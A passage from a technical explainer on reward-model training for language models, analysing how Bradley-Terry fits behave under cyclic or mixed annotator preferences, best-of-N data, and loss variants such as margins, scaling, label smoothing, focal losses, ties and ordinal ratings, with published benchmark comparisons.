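The solution changes if some pairs are more common than others. Suppose the developers draw both responses in each pair at random from a source that produces A twice as often as B or C. In 1,500 comparisons between different responses, A meets B 600 times, A meets C 600 times, and B meets C 300 times. A still wins half of its comparisons, but C now wins 500 of 900 and B only 400 of 900. The balanced scores are 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B. The model predicts that C beats B 58% of the time, although B actually wins 67% of the time. With the same annotator preferences, A would come first if B were the common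 response, and B would come first if C were.

The work on Nash learning proves that this is general. When developers draw both responses from the same distribution, the fitted model gets each response's average win rate against that distribution exactly right. If it gets some individual pair wrong, there is another distribution over the same responses that would have produced different score gaps. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a related result without assuming how the pairs arise. They show that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average of

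$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1 - q)\ln\frac{1 - q}{1 - p}$$

over the pairs in the data, where $q$ is the true probability that one of the two responses wins and $p$ is the model's prediction for it. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two probabilities agree. If the model can't match every pair, it gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones, and pairs that never appear have no influence at all.

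One alternative is a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts which one wins. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to assign each response a score. But a cycle has no best response, so the developers need another training rule. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains the language model toward a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time.

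### Mixed annotators and the Borda count

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that would justify the Bradley-Terry model for a group of annotators. The assumptions are that each response has one true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. The logistic assumption can fail when the population is divided into groups with opposite tastes.

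Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B always beats C. If every pair is equally common, the average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. The fitted model scores B 0.31 higher than A and predicts that B wins 58% of their comparisons, although 60% of annotators prefer A. If the data compared only A and B, the model would score A 0.41 higher, so adding comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of A and B.

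The balance condition explains why B comes first. When all pairs are equally common, an option's predicted average win rate rises with its score, so matching the observed averages puts the scores in the same order as those averages. Ranking options by average win rate is the same as using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter places below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when labels depend on something the model can't observe, such as who the annotator was. They proposed estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that a wide distribution would indicate disagreement.

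Small changes in the population can also have large effects when a developer maximises the score. In another example from the work on Nash learning, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle. If one group makes up slightly less than a third of the population, response A has the highest score, and if it makes up slightly more, B does. A language model trained only to maximise the reward would switch from always giving A to always giving B, even though the scores had barely changed. The Nash method's mixture of responses would change only slightly.

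### Scores as density ratios

Some datasets don't involve a judge who compares two given responses. A developer may take the chosen responses from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show what the scores mean in that case. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that the chosen source produces response $y$, and $p_-(y)$ the probability that the rejected source does. If the two draws are independent, the probability that $y$ is the chosen one in a pair containing $y$ and $y'$ is

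$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y') + p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator turns this into the logistic function of a score gap, with

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

plus a constant that can differ between prompts. The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits such data exactly, whatever the two sources are. If one response makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, its score is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If another makes up 20% and 40%, its score is −0.69. The gap of 1.79 predicts that the first wins 86% of the time when they meet, and $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ against $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ gives the same answer.

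This formula has no term for quality. If the strong model opens its answers with a stock phrase ten times as often as the weak one, and the answers are otherwise alike, the phrase adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the score. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore give higher scores for the strong model's habits as well as for its skill.

### What best-of-N data teach

In best-of-N preference data, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or one picked at random from those not chosen. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) used the density ratio to work out which scores such data produce.

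They began with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw, independent of the chosen one. Let $F$ be the fraction of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response. If there are many possible responses, each of them rare, the best of $N$ draws is about $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely to be this response as a single draw is. The score is then approximately

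$$(N - 1)\ln F + \text{constant}$$

If the rejected response is the worst of $N$ separate draws, the score is approximately $(N - 1)\ln\frac{F}{1 - F}$ plus a constant. The table gives the resulting score gaps for $N = 4$.

| Responses compared | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 50th percentile | 4.83 | 6.59 |
| 50th and 90th percentile | 1.76 | 6.59 |
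| 90th and 99th percentile | 0.29 | 7.19 |

Both formulas preserve the judge's order, but a response's score depends only on its rank among the responses the language model tends to write. A response at the 99th percentile gets the same score whether it is far better or barely better than one at the 90th. With random rejected responses, the scores at the top of the range are also close together, so small errors in the fitted scores can put good responses in the wrong order.

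In practice, the two responses are dependent because they come from the same set of $N$. With a consistent judge, the chosen response is always the better one, so the data are separable and the best-fitting scores are infinite unless something limits them. With such a limit, the fitted gaps approach those of the simplified version as $N$ grows. The remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the set.

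As $N$ grows, the gaps grow in proportion, which makes the right order easier to learn from few comparisons. But the chosen responses also come increasingly from the very top, so the data contain few comparisons among ordinary responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this scarcity with connectivity, a graded version of the condition for a unique solution. Connectivity depends on how far two reward functions can disagree on the test pairs while nearly agreeing on the training pairs, and it can fall exponentially with $N$.

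In their simulations with independent rejected responses, a large $N$ was better when data were scarce. From about 8,000 comparisons on, $N = 2$ did at least as well as any larger value. With 131,072 comparisons, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$. They also trained linear score heads on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with an existing reward model as the judge. A large $N$ again helped with few comparisons, but $N = 2$ never overtook it. About 2,000 comparisons with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,000 with $N = 2$. The $N = 2$ setting needed four times as many labels but half as many generated responses. The judge was perfectly consistent, so this experiment didn't test how the choice of $N$ interacts with human disagreement.

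### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues respond to doubts about the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Developers use it to find good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same ones. They therefore propose an alternative, an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether a single response was chosen or rejected, and report that it worked well across more than 12,000 training runs. The density ratio may explain why the two methods can agree. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, the log-odds of an ideal classifier are $\ln(p_+/p_-)$, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry score for independent draws.

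Best-of-N sampling only ranks responses to a single prompt, so squaring positive scores or adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change which response it picks. The same is true of rejection sampling if developers keep the best response to every prompt. If they instead keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold, scores for different prompts must also share a common zero.

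Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Scores of 0, 1 and 5 have the same order but lead to about 1%, 2% and 98%. The second reward model would make the language model's responses far less varied, and any mistake about the top response would do far more harm.

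The ranking of individual responses may not determine which of two policies is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three responses, scored 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 9$ (about 2.2), and a language model that must produce the worst response twice as often as the best. If the model produces only those two, its average score is 0.73, compared with 0.69 if it always gives the middle response. Lowering the top score to 2.0 would keep the ranking the same but reduce the mixture's average to 0.67, making the middle response the better choice. Even with the original scores, which describe the preferences perfectly, the middle response beats the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons, so the policy with the highest average score is not always the one most likely to win.

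Sun and colleagues also assume that each response has a true value, which guarantees that a correct order exists. The three-item cycle has no correct order, and the order the model learns depends on which response the developers happened to sample most.

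## Losses that change how much a comparison counts

A large prediction error can come from a wrong label as easily as from a wrong score. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, when the scores of two responses differ by 3, a wrong label produces a gradient about twenty times as large as a correct one. Researchers have tried trusting every label a little less, using the annotator's stated strength of preference, and focusing training on the pairs that are hard for the model. Each change assumes something about how people label.

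### How reliable the labels are

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge which response in each pair was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Much of that rise comes from the selection, because discarding labels that disagree necessarily increases agreement, so 0.489 better reflects how people label.

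Slight preferences seemed less reliable than strong ones. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of the difference came from "slightly better" labels. This may be because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses, or because people favour the response they read last.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, checked labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. They sorted 512 training pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than 50% of the time in the fifth with the smallest. The reward model had trained on these same labels, which probably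 exaggerates the contrast, but GPT-4's repeated answers were also less consistent on the close pairs.

Random errors shrink the score gaps without changing the order. If annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons at random, a response that should win 95.3% of the time wins only 86.2%, and the fitted gap falls from 3 to 1.83. A true gap of 1 falls to 0.78. Errors that follow a pattern, such as favoring whichever response comes second or looks more polished, are worse because the model can learn the pattern.

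Evidence from real datasets is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF and two other public datasets judged at most 60% of RewardBench's difficult chat pairs correctly, while the same base model trained on the carefully annotated HelpSteer2 judged over 80% correctly. They attribute the gap to noisy labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. In their own, better controlled test, putting back the 10% of pairs with widely spread labels lowered their model's RewardBench average from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%. More data therefore made the model slightly worse, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

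Dropping a pair is the bluntest way to change how much it counts, and developers disagree about which pairs to drop. Lin and colleagues removed pairs with small gaps, which makes sense if most of those pairs are labeled wrong, and reported better language models after reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did nearly the opposite with their safety data. They left out the ordinary safety pairs, which an early version of their reward model already ranked correctly, and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Removing easy pairs like this makes sense if the hard ones have good labels.

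### Smoothed and soft labels

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing constant $\varepsilon$, the loss is

$$L = -(1 - \varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

The push on the gap works out as

$$(1 - \varepsilon)(1 - p) - \varepsilon p = 1 - p - \varepsilon$$

Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every push. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push reaches zero when $p$ is 0.9, which is a gap of 2.2. Beyond that, even a correct label pulls the two scores back together. Under the plain loss, the gap keeps growing on pairs with only one label, and smoothing prevents this.

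Label smoothing does little about wrong labels. At a gap of −3, the push falls only from 0.953 to 0.853. Smoothing also adds to the shrinkage that random errors cause. In the example where errors reduced a gap of 3 to 1.83, training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would reduce it further, to 1.32.

A loss that did correct for random errors would use the probability of seeing the label, allowing for the chance $\varepsilon$ that the annotator slipped:

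$$L = -\log\left[(1 - \varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1 - p)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss's push is 0.26 at a gap of −3 and only 0.02 at a gap of −6. The more confidently the model disagrees with a label, the more the loss treats the label as a slip. This is right when the annotator did slip, but when the model is wrong, training almost ignores the comparison that would have corrected it. Any formula that uses only the gap and the label has this trade-off.

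If three of four annotators prefer the same response, the developers can use 0.75 as a soft label $q$. The loss is then $-q\log\sigma(d) - (1 - q)\log\sigma(-d)$, and the push is $q - p$, which is zero when the model predicts the observed split. This assumes that disagreement between annotators reflects a real division of opinion. Measuring that division is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 97 annotations of the same pair.

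They use the difference between the two losses to argue for keeping pairs with large gaps, where a single label should be a good substitute for the soft one. For one pair, this difference is $(1 - q)\,|d|$. They then average the two factors separately, as if the preference probability and the gap were unrelated, although they estimate the probability from the gap. If $q = \sigma(d)$, the difference is zero for equal scores, rises to 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. This supports preferring large gaps to moderate ones, but it doesn't explain why pairs with nearly equal scores should be harmful. GPT-4's poor agreement with the labels on those pairs is a better reason to distrust them.

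*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found soft labels useful for pairs with the strongest preferences. Without them, training loss on these pairs fell quickly while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, which the researchers believe led the model to learn more general features.

### Margins and scaling

When annotators record how much better a response is, the developers can put that strength, $m$, into the loss in two ways. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, subtracts a margin from the gap:

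$$L = -\log\sigma(d - m)$$

Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the strength:

$$L = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

Their scale gives "slightly better" a strength of 1, "better" 2 and "much better" 3.

With a margin, the push is $1 - \sigma(d - m)$, which is the plain curve moved to the right by $m$. A margin of 3 therefore gives the same push at a gap of 4 as the plain loss gives at a gap of 1. With scaling, the push is $m(1 - p)$, which is the plain curve made $m$ times as tall. For a pair labeled "much better" with a gap of 1, the plain push is 0.269. A margin of 3 raises it to $1 - \sigma(-2) = 0.881$, and scaling by 3 raises it to $3 \times 0.269 = 0.807$.

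The two losses settle on different scores, even though they look almost the same in that example. Suppose one response beats another in 75% of comparisons, always with a strength of 3. Under the plain loss, the pushes from the comparisons it wins and loses balance at a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Scaling multiplies both pushes by the same factor, so the gap stays at 1.10. Adding a margin moves the gap to 3.70, where the model's $\sigma(d)$ is 98%, although people prefer the response only 75% of the time. With a margin, $\sigma(d)$ therefore no longer predicts how often people will agree with the model. The larger gaps would also affect reinforcement learning.

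Scaling the loss can also change the solution when preference strength depends on which response wins. If 60% of annotators find A slightly better than B and 40% find B much better than A, the plain loss gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The scaled loss counts each vote for B three times and puts B ahead by 0.69. With a margin, A stays ahead by 0.40, because one label's gradient with respect to the reward difference can't exceed 1 in size, however strongly the annotator prefers B.

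Scaling therefore assumes that one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. Wang and colleagues describe scaling as equivalent to sampling strongly preferred pairs more often. Only the relative weights matter much, because Adam rescales its updates, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying every pair's loss by the same factor. Using a margin instead assumes that "much better" corresponds to a particular difference in the model's scores, and that this difference is the same for every annotator and every kind of prompt.

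### Focal losses

A focal loss reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses a loss whose central part is

$$L = -(1 - p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls. It also multiplies each pair's loss by the square root of the preference strength, a milder version of scaling. InternLM2, a language model from 2024, had a reward model trained with a related loss, which Lin and colleagues describe as adding a "difficulty decay coefficient".

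Differentiating the focal loss gives a push of

$$(1 - p)^{\gamma}\left(1 - p - \gamma\,p\log p\right)$$

The table compares the push for each loss at three gaps, using a strength of 3 where the loss takes one.

| Loss | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Smoothed, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.169 | −0.053 | 0.853 |
| Margin, $m = 3$ | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
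| Scaled, $m = 3$ | 0.807 | 0.142 | 2.858 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.053 | 0.0003 | 1.127 |

The last two columns compare a correct label with a reversed one on a well-separated pair. The reversed label produces a gradient 20 times as large as the correct one under the plain loss and about 3,600 times as large under the focal loss. The focal loss makes sense if hard pairs are mostly informative, but on noisy data it gives mislabelled pairs even more influence than they already have.

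A margin of 3 lowers the ratio of the wrong label's gradient to a correct label's gradient to 2. The wrong label's gradient barely changes, but correct labels keep pushing the scores apart long after the model has the order right, so they can outweigh more wrong labels.

Scaling leaves the ratio of the wrong label's push to the correct label's push at 20 if both labels are equally strong. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that annotators make more mistakes when the preference is slight. A wrong "slightly better" label at a gap of −3 has a push of 0.953, and a correct "much better" label at a gap of 3 has a push of 0.142, so the ratio falls to 6.7. Scaling therefore offers some protection if mistakes are concentrated among slight preferences, and the position effect in Wang and colleagues' data suggests they may be.

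Their second argument for scaling is less convincing. At a gap of 1 with a strength of 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they suggest that such a high loss could lead the model away from a correct prediction. But the margin loss always pushes the gap upward, so that comparison alone can't reverse the order of its pair. The two losses also push the gap almost equally hard, with gradients of 0.881 and 0.807 in size. They differ most on serious mistakes. At a gap of −3, the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard as the margin loss, because the strength multiplies a gradient that would otherwise stay below 1.

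### Ties

Annotators sometimes can't choose between two responses, but this often doesn't show in the datasets used for reward models. Wang and colleagues offered no option for equally good responses, so that annotators would look harder for small differences. The labels averaged zero for 22% of pairs, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, also excluded pairs with equal or nearly equal preferences, on the grounds that they introduce ambiguity.

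Forcing annotators to choose can bias the labels. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter response when they considered two responses otherwise tied. A reward model trained on those labels may learn to penalise length because of the instructions rather than anyone's preference.

A tie is evidence that two scores should be close, so dropping ties makes the gap between them larger. Suppose A wins 50 comparisons against B, loses 20 and ties 30. Without the ties, the gap is $\ln(50/20) = 0.92$. Counting each tie as half a win for each side reduces it to 0.62.

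Statisticians have a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties a probability of their own, known as the Rao-Kupper model. It supposes that an annotator perceives the gap with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $t$. If the error follows a logistic distribution, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d - t), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-d - t)$$

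and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. In the example, a gap of 0.69 and a threshold of 0.69 reproduce all three proportions exactly.

In this model, a tie pushes the score gap $d$ by $1 - \sigma(d + t) - \sigma(d - t)$, where $t$ is the threshold. This push is zero when the scores are equal and otherwise pulls them together. With the same threshold as before, a tie at a gap of 1 pulls with a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.23 when training counts the tie as half a win for each side.

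The formula for a win is the margin loss with $t$ as the margin. A margin therefore has a clear meaning when the data also include ties, because the ties keep the reward gaps from growing too large. If developers drop the ties but keep the margin, nothing limits the gaps.

### A matched comparison of three losses

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the backbone. One set started directly from that language model, and the other started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 by minimising squared error. The table gives their RewardBench accuracy.

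| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% | 91.5% |
| Language model | Margin | 98.0% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Language model | Scaled | 97.8% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Rating model | Plain | 98.9% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| Rating model | Margin | 98.3% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
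| Rating model | Scaled | 98.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 93.7% |

Scaling scored 1.2 points higher than the plain loss with the first starting point and 1.0 higher with the second. It gained about 3 points on difficult chat with both, but on reasoning it lost 1.9 points with one and gained 1.3 with the other. The margin gained nothing with the first starting point and 0.3 points with the second.

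The rating model scored 93.0% before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. The researchers conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if training makes full use of the strength of each preference.

These differences are small given how the scores were produced. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss, tested several checkpoints from each run, and reported the one with the best RewardBench average, which makes all the scores somewhat higher than they would be on fresh data. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so an overall accuracy of about 92% has a standard error of roughly half a point, even before counting variation between training runs. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the best of these models from 93.7% to 93.3%. The comparison is still unusually fair, since every loss had the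 same data and the same search over learning rates and checkpoints.

The advantage was not visible when the researchers used the three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. The researchers say scaled DPO performed best, but the differences on these two tests are too small to tell the three versions apart.

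### Which gains other researchers have reproduced

Several groups have reported gains from margins. *Llama 2* found that a margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner and that a larger margin improved it further. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that adding a margin to all the data helped. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, a margin alone made little difference because their gaps were already large, and combining it with soft labels worked better.

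*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints RewardBench results from an earlier study of reward models built on Gemma 2B.

| Training pairs | Plain | Margin | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| 40,000 | 64.2% | 66.1% | 61.1% |

The margin gained about 2 points at both dataset sizes, but with 40,000 pairs, accuracy on reasoning rose by 14.3 points while accuracy on safety fell by 9.4. Label smoothing helped with the larger dataset and hurt with the smaller one, the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly prevented overfitting on limited data.

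In the NormBT experiments, however, Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain from margins, scaling or smoothing. Scaling changed the average by +0.3 points on one backbone and −0.4 on the other. One of their backbones was also Gemma 2B, trained on 80,000 pairs from the same collection as the 400,000. With the plain loss and a carefully tuned learning rate, it scored 72.3%, higher than any result in the table above. The training procedures may differ in other ways, but this suggests that tuning the plain loss well can matter more than choosing between these alternatives.

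Liu and colleagues tested focal, hinge, temperature-adjusted and margin-based losses and report that the plain loss "consistently outperforms" them. Much of their reward models' success came from selecting about 80,000 pairs out of 378,000. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models and data grew.

More than one group has therefore found a gain from the margin, but not reliably, and its largest supporter abandoned it. The scaled loss's gain of about one point did not reappear clearly on smaller models with different data. This doesn't refute the original result, because the value of scaling depends on the quality of the strength labels, and Wang and colleagues had averaged several human judgements for each pair. Their averaged strengths correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings, and most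 datasets have no strength labels of comparable quality.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) tries to avoid the cost of such labels by setting each margin from the reward model's own confidence. It reports better accuracy and results in later training. But the margin can't contain information the model lacks. If the model is confident because a response is long, the margin would reinforce the preference for length.

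### Ordinal reward models

An ordinal scale has ordered categories without fixed distances between them, and "slightly better, better, much better" is one. The threshold model for ties extends naturally to such a scale. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when they perceive a gap between 0 and 2, and "much better" when it is larger. A "much better" label then gives exactly the margin loss with $m = 2$. A "slightly better" label gives a push of

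$$1 - \sigma(d) - \sigma(d - 2)$$

which is zero at a gap of 1. At a gap of 3 it is −0.68, so the label pulls the scores closer together. This uses information that margins and scaling discard. Under both of those losses, "slightly better" always pushes the scores apart, even when the model already considers the chosen response far superior.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered categories in the reward model's output instead of the label. The model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the language model assigns to those nine digits. The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that its rating is higher:

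$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{9} p_c(k)\sum_{j<k} p_r(j)$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rating probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Training minimises $-\log P$. To get a single score for later use, the model averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the chosen response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so $P = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Given that the chosen response won, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it got a 7 from 0.6 to 0.75. The gradient equals the change in each rating's probability, so it pushes the model's raw output for 7 up by 0.15 and its output for 5 down by 0.15. Each rating therefore has its own prediction error, which cannot exceed 1.

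Like the score distributions proposed for mixed annotators, these rating distributions can express uncertainty and disagreement. But the formula treats equal ratings as if the chosen response had lost. If the model gives both responses a 5 with certainty, then $P = 0$, so training on a close pair has to separate the ratings or make them less certain.

The developers also used labels that classed each response as good, normal or bad. Their extra training step shifts probability toward ratings 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. These labels help give a score the same meaning across prompts, which comparisons within each prompt can't do.

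The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 role-playing prompts, each with five to ten responses. The overall score is the average of pairwise accuracy and three measures of how well the model identifies the best and worst responses.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
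| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal model was only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than the Bradley-Terry model with a margin. When the general data was added, the margin model was more accurate on pairs, at 75.3% against 74.4%. Most of the remaining improvement came from the quality labels. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the plain one lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across several benchmarks, about as much as the scaled loss gained in its developers' own tests.

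The quality labels brought no clear benefit on general benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 74.2 to 73.9, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.1 to 73.8. The developers suspect the annotation was the cause, since a language model supplied the general labels and people made only simple corrections, whereas the role-play labels were more detailed.
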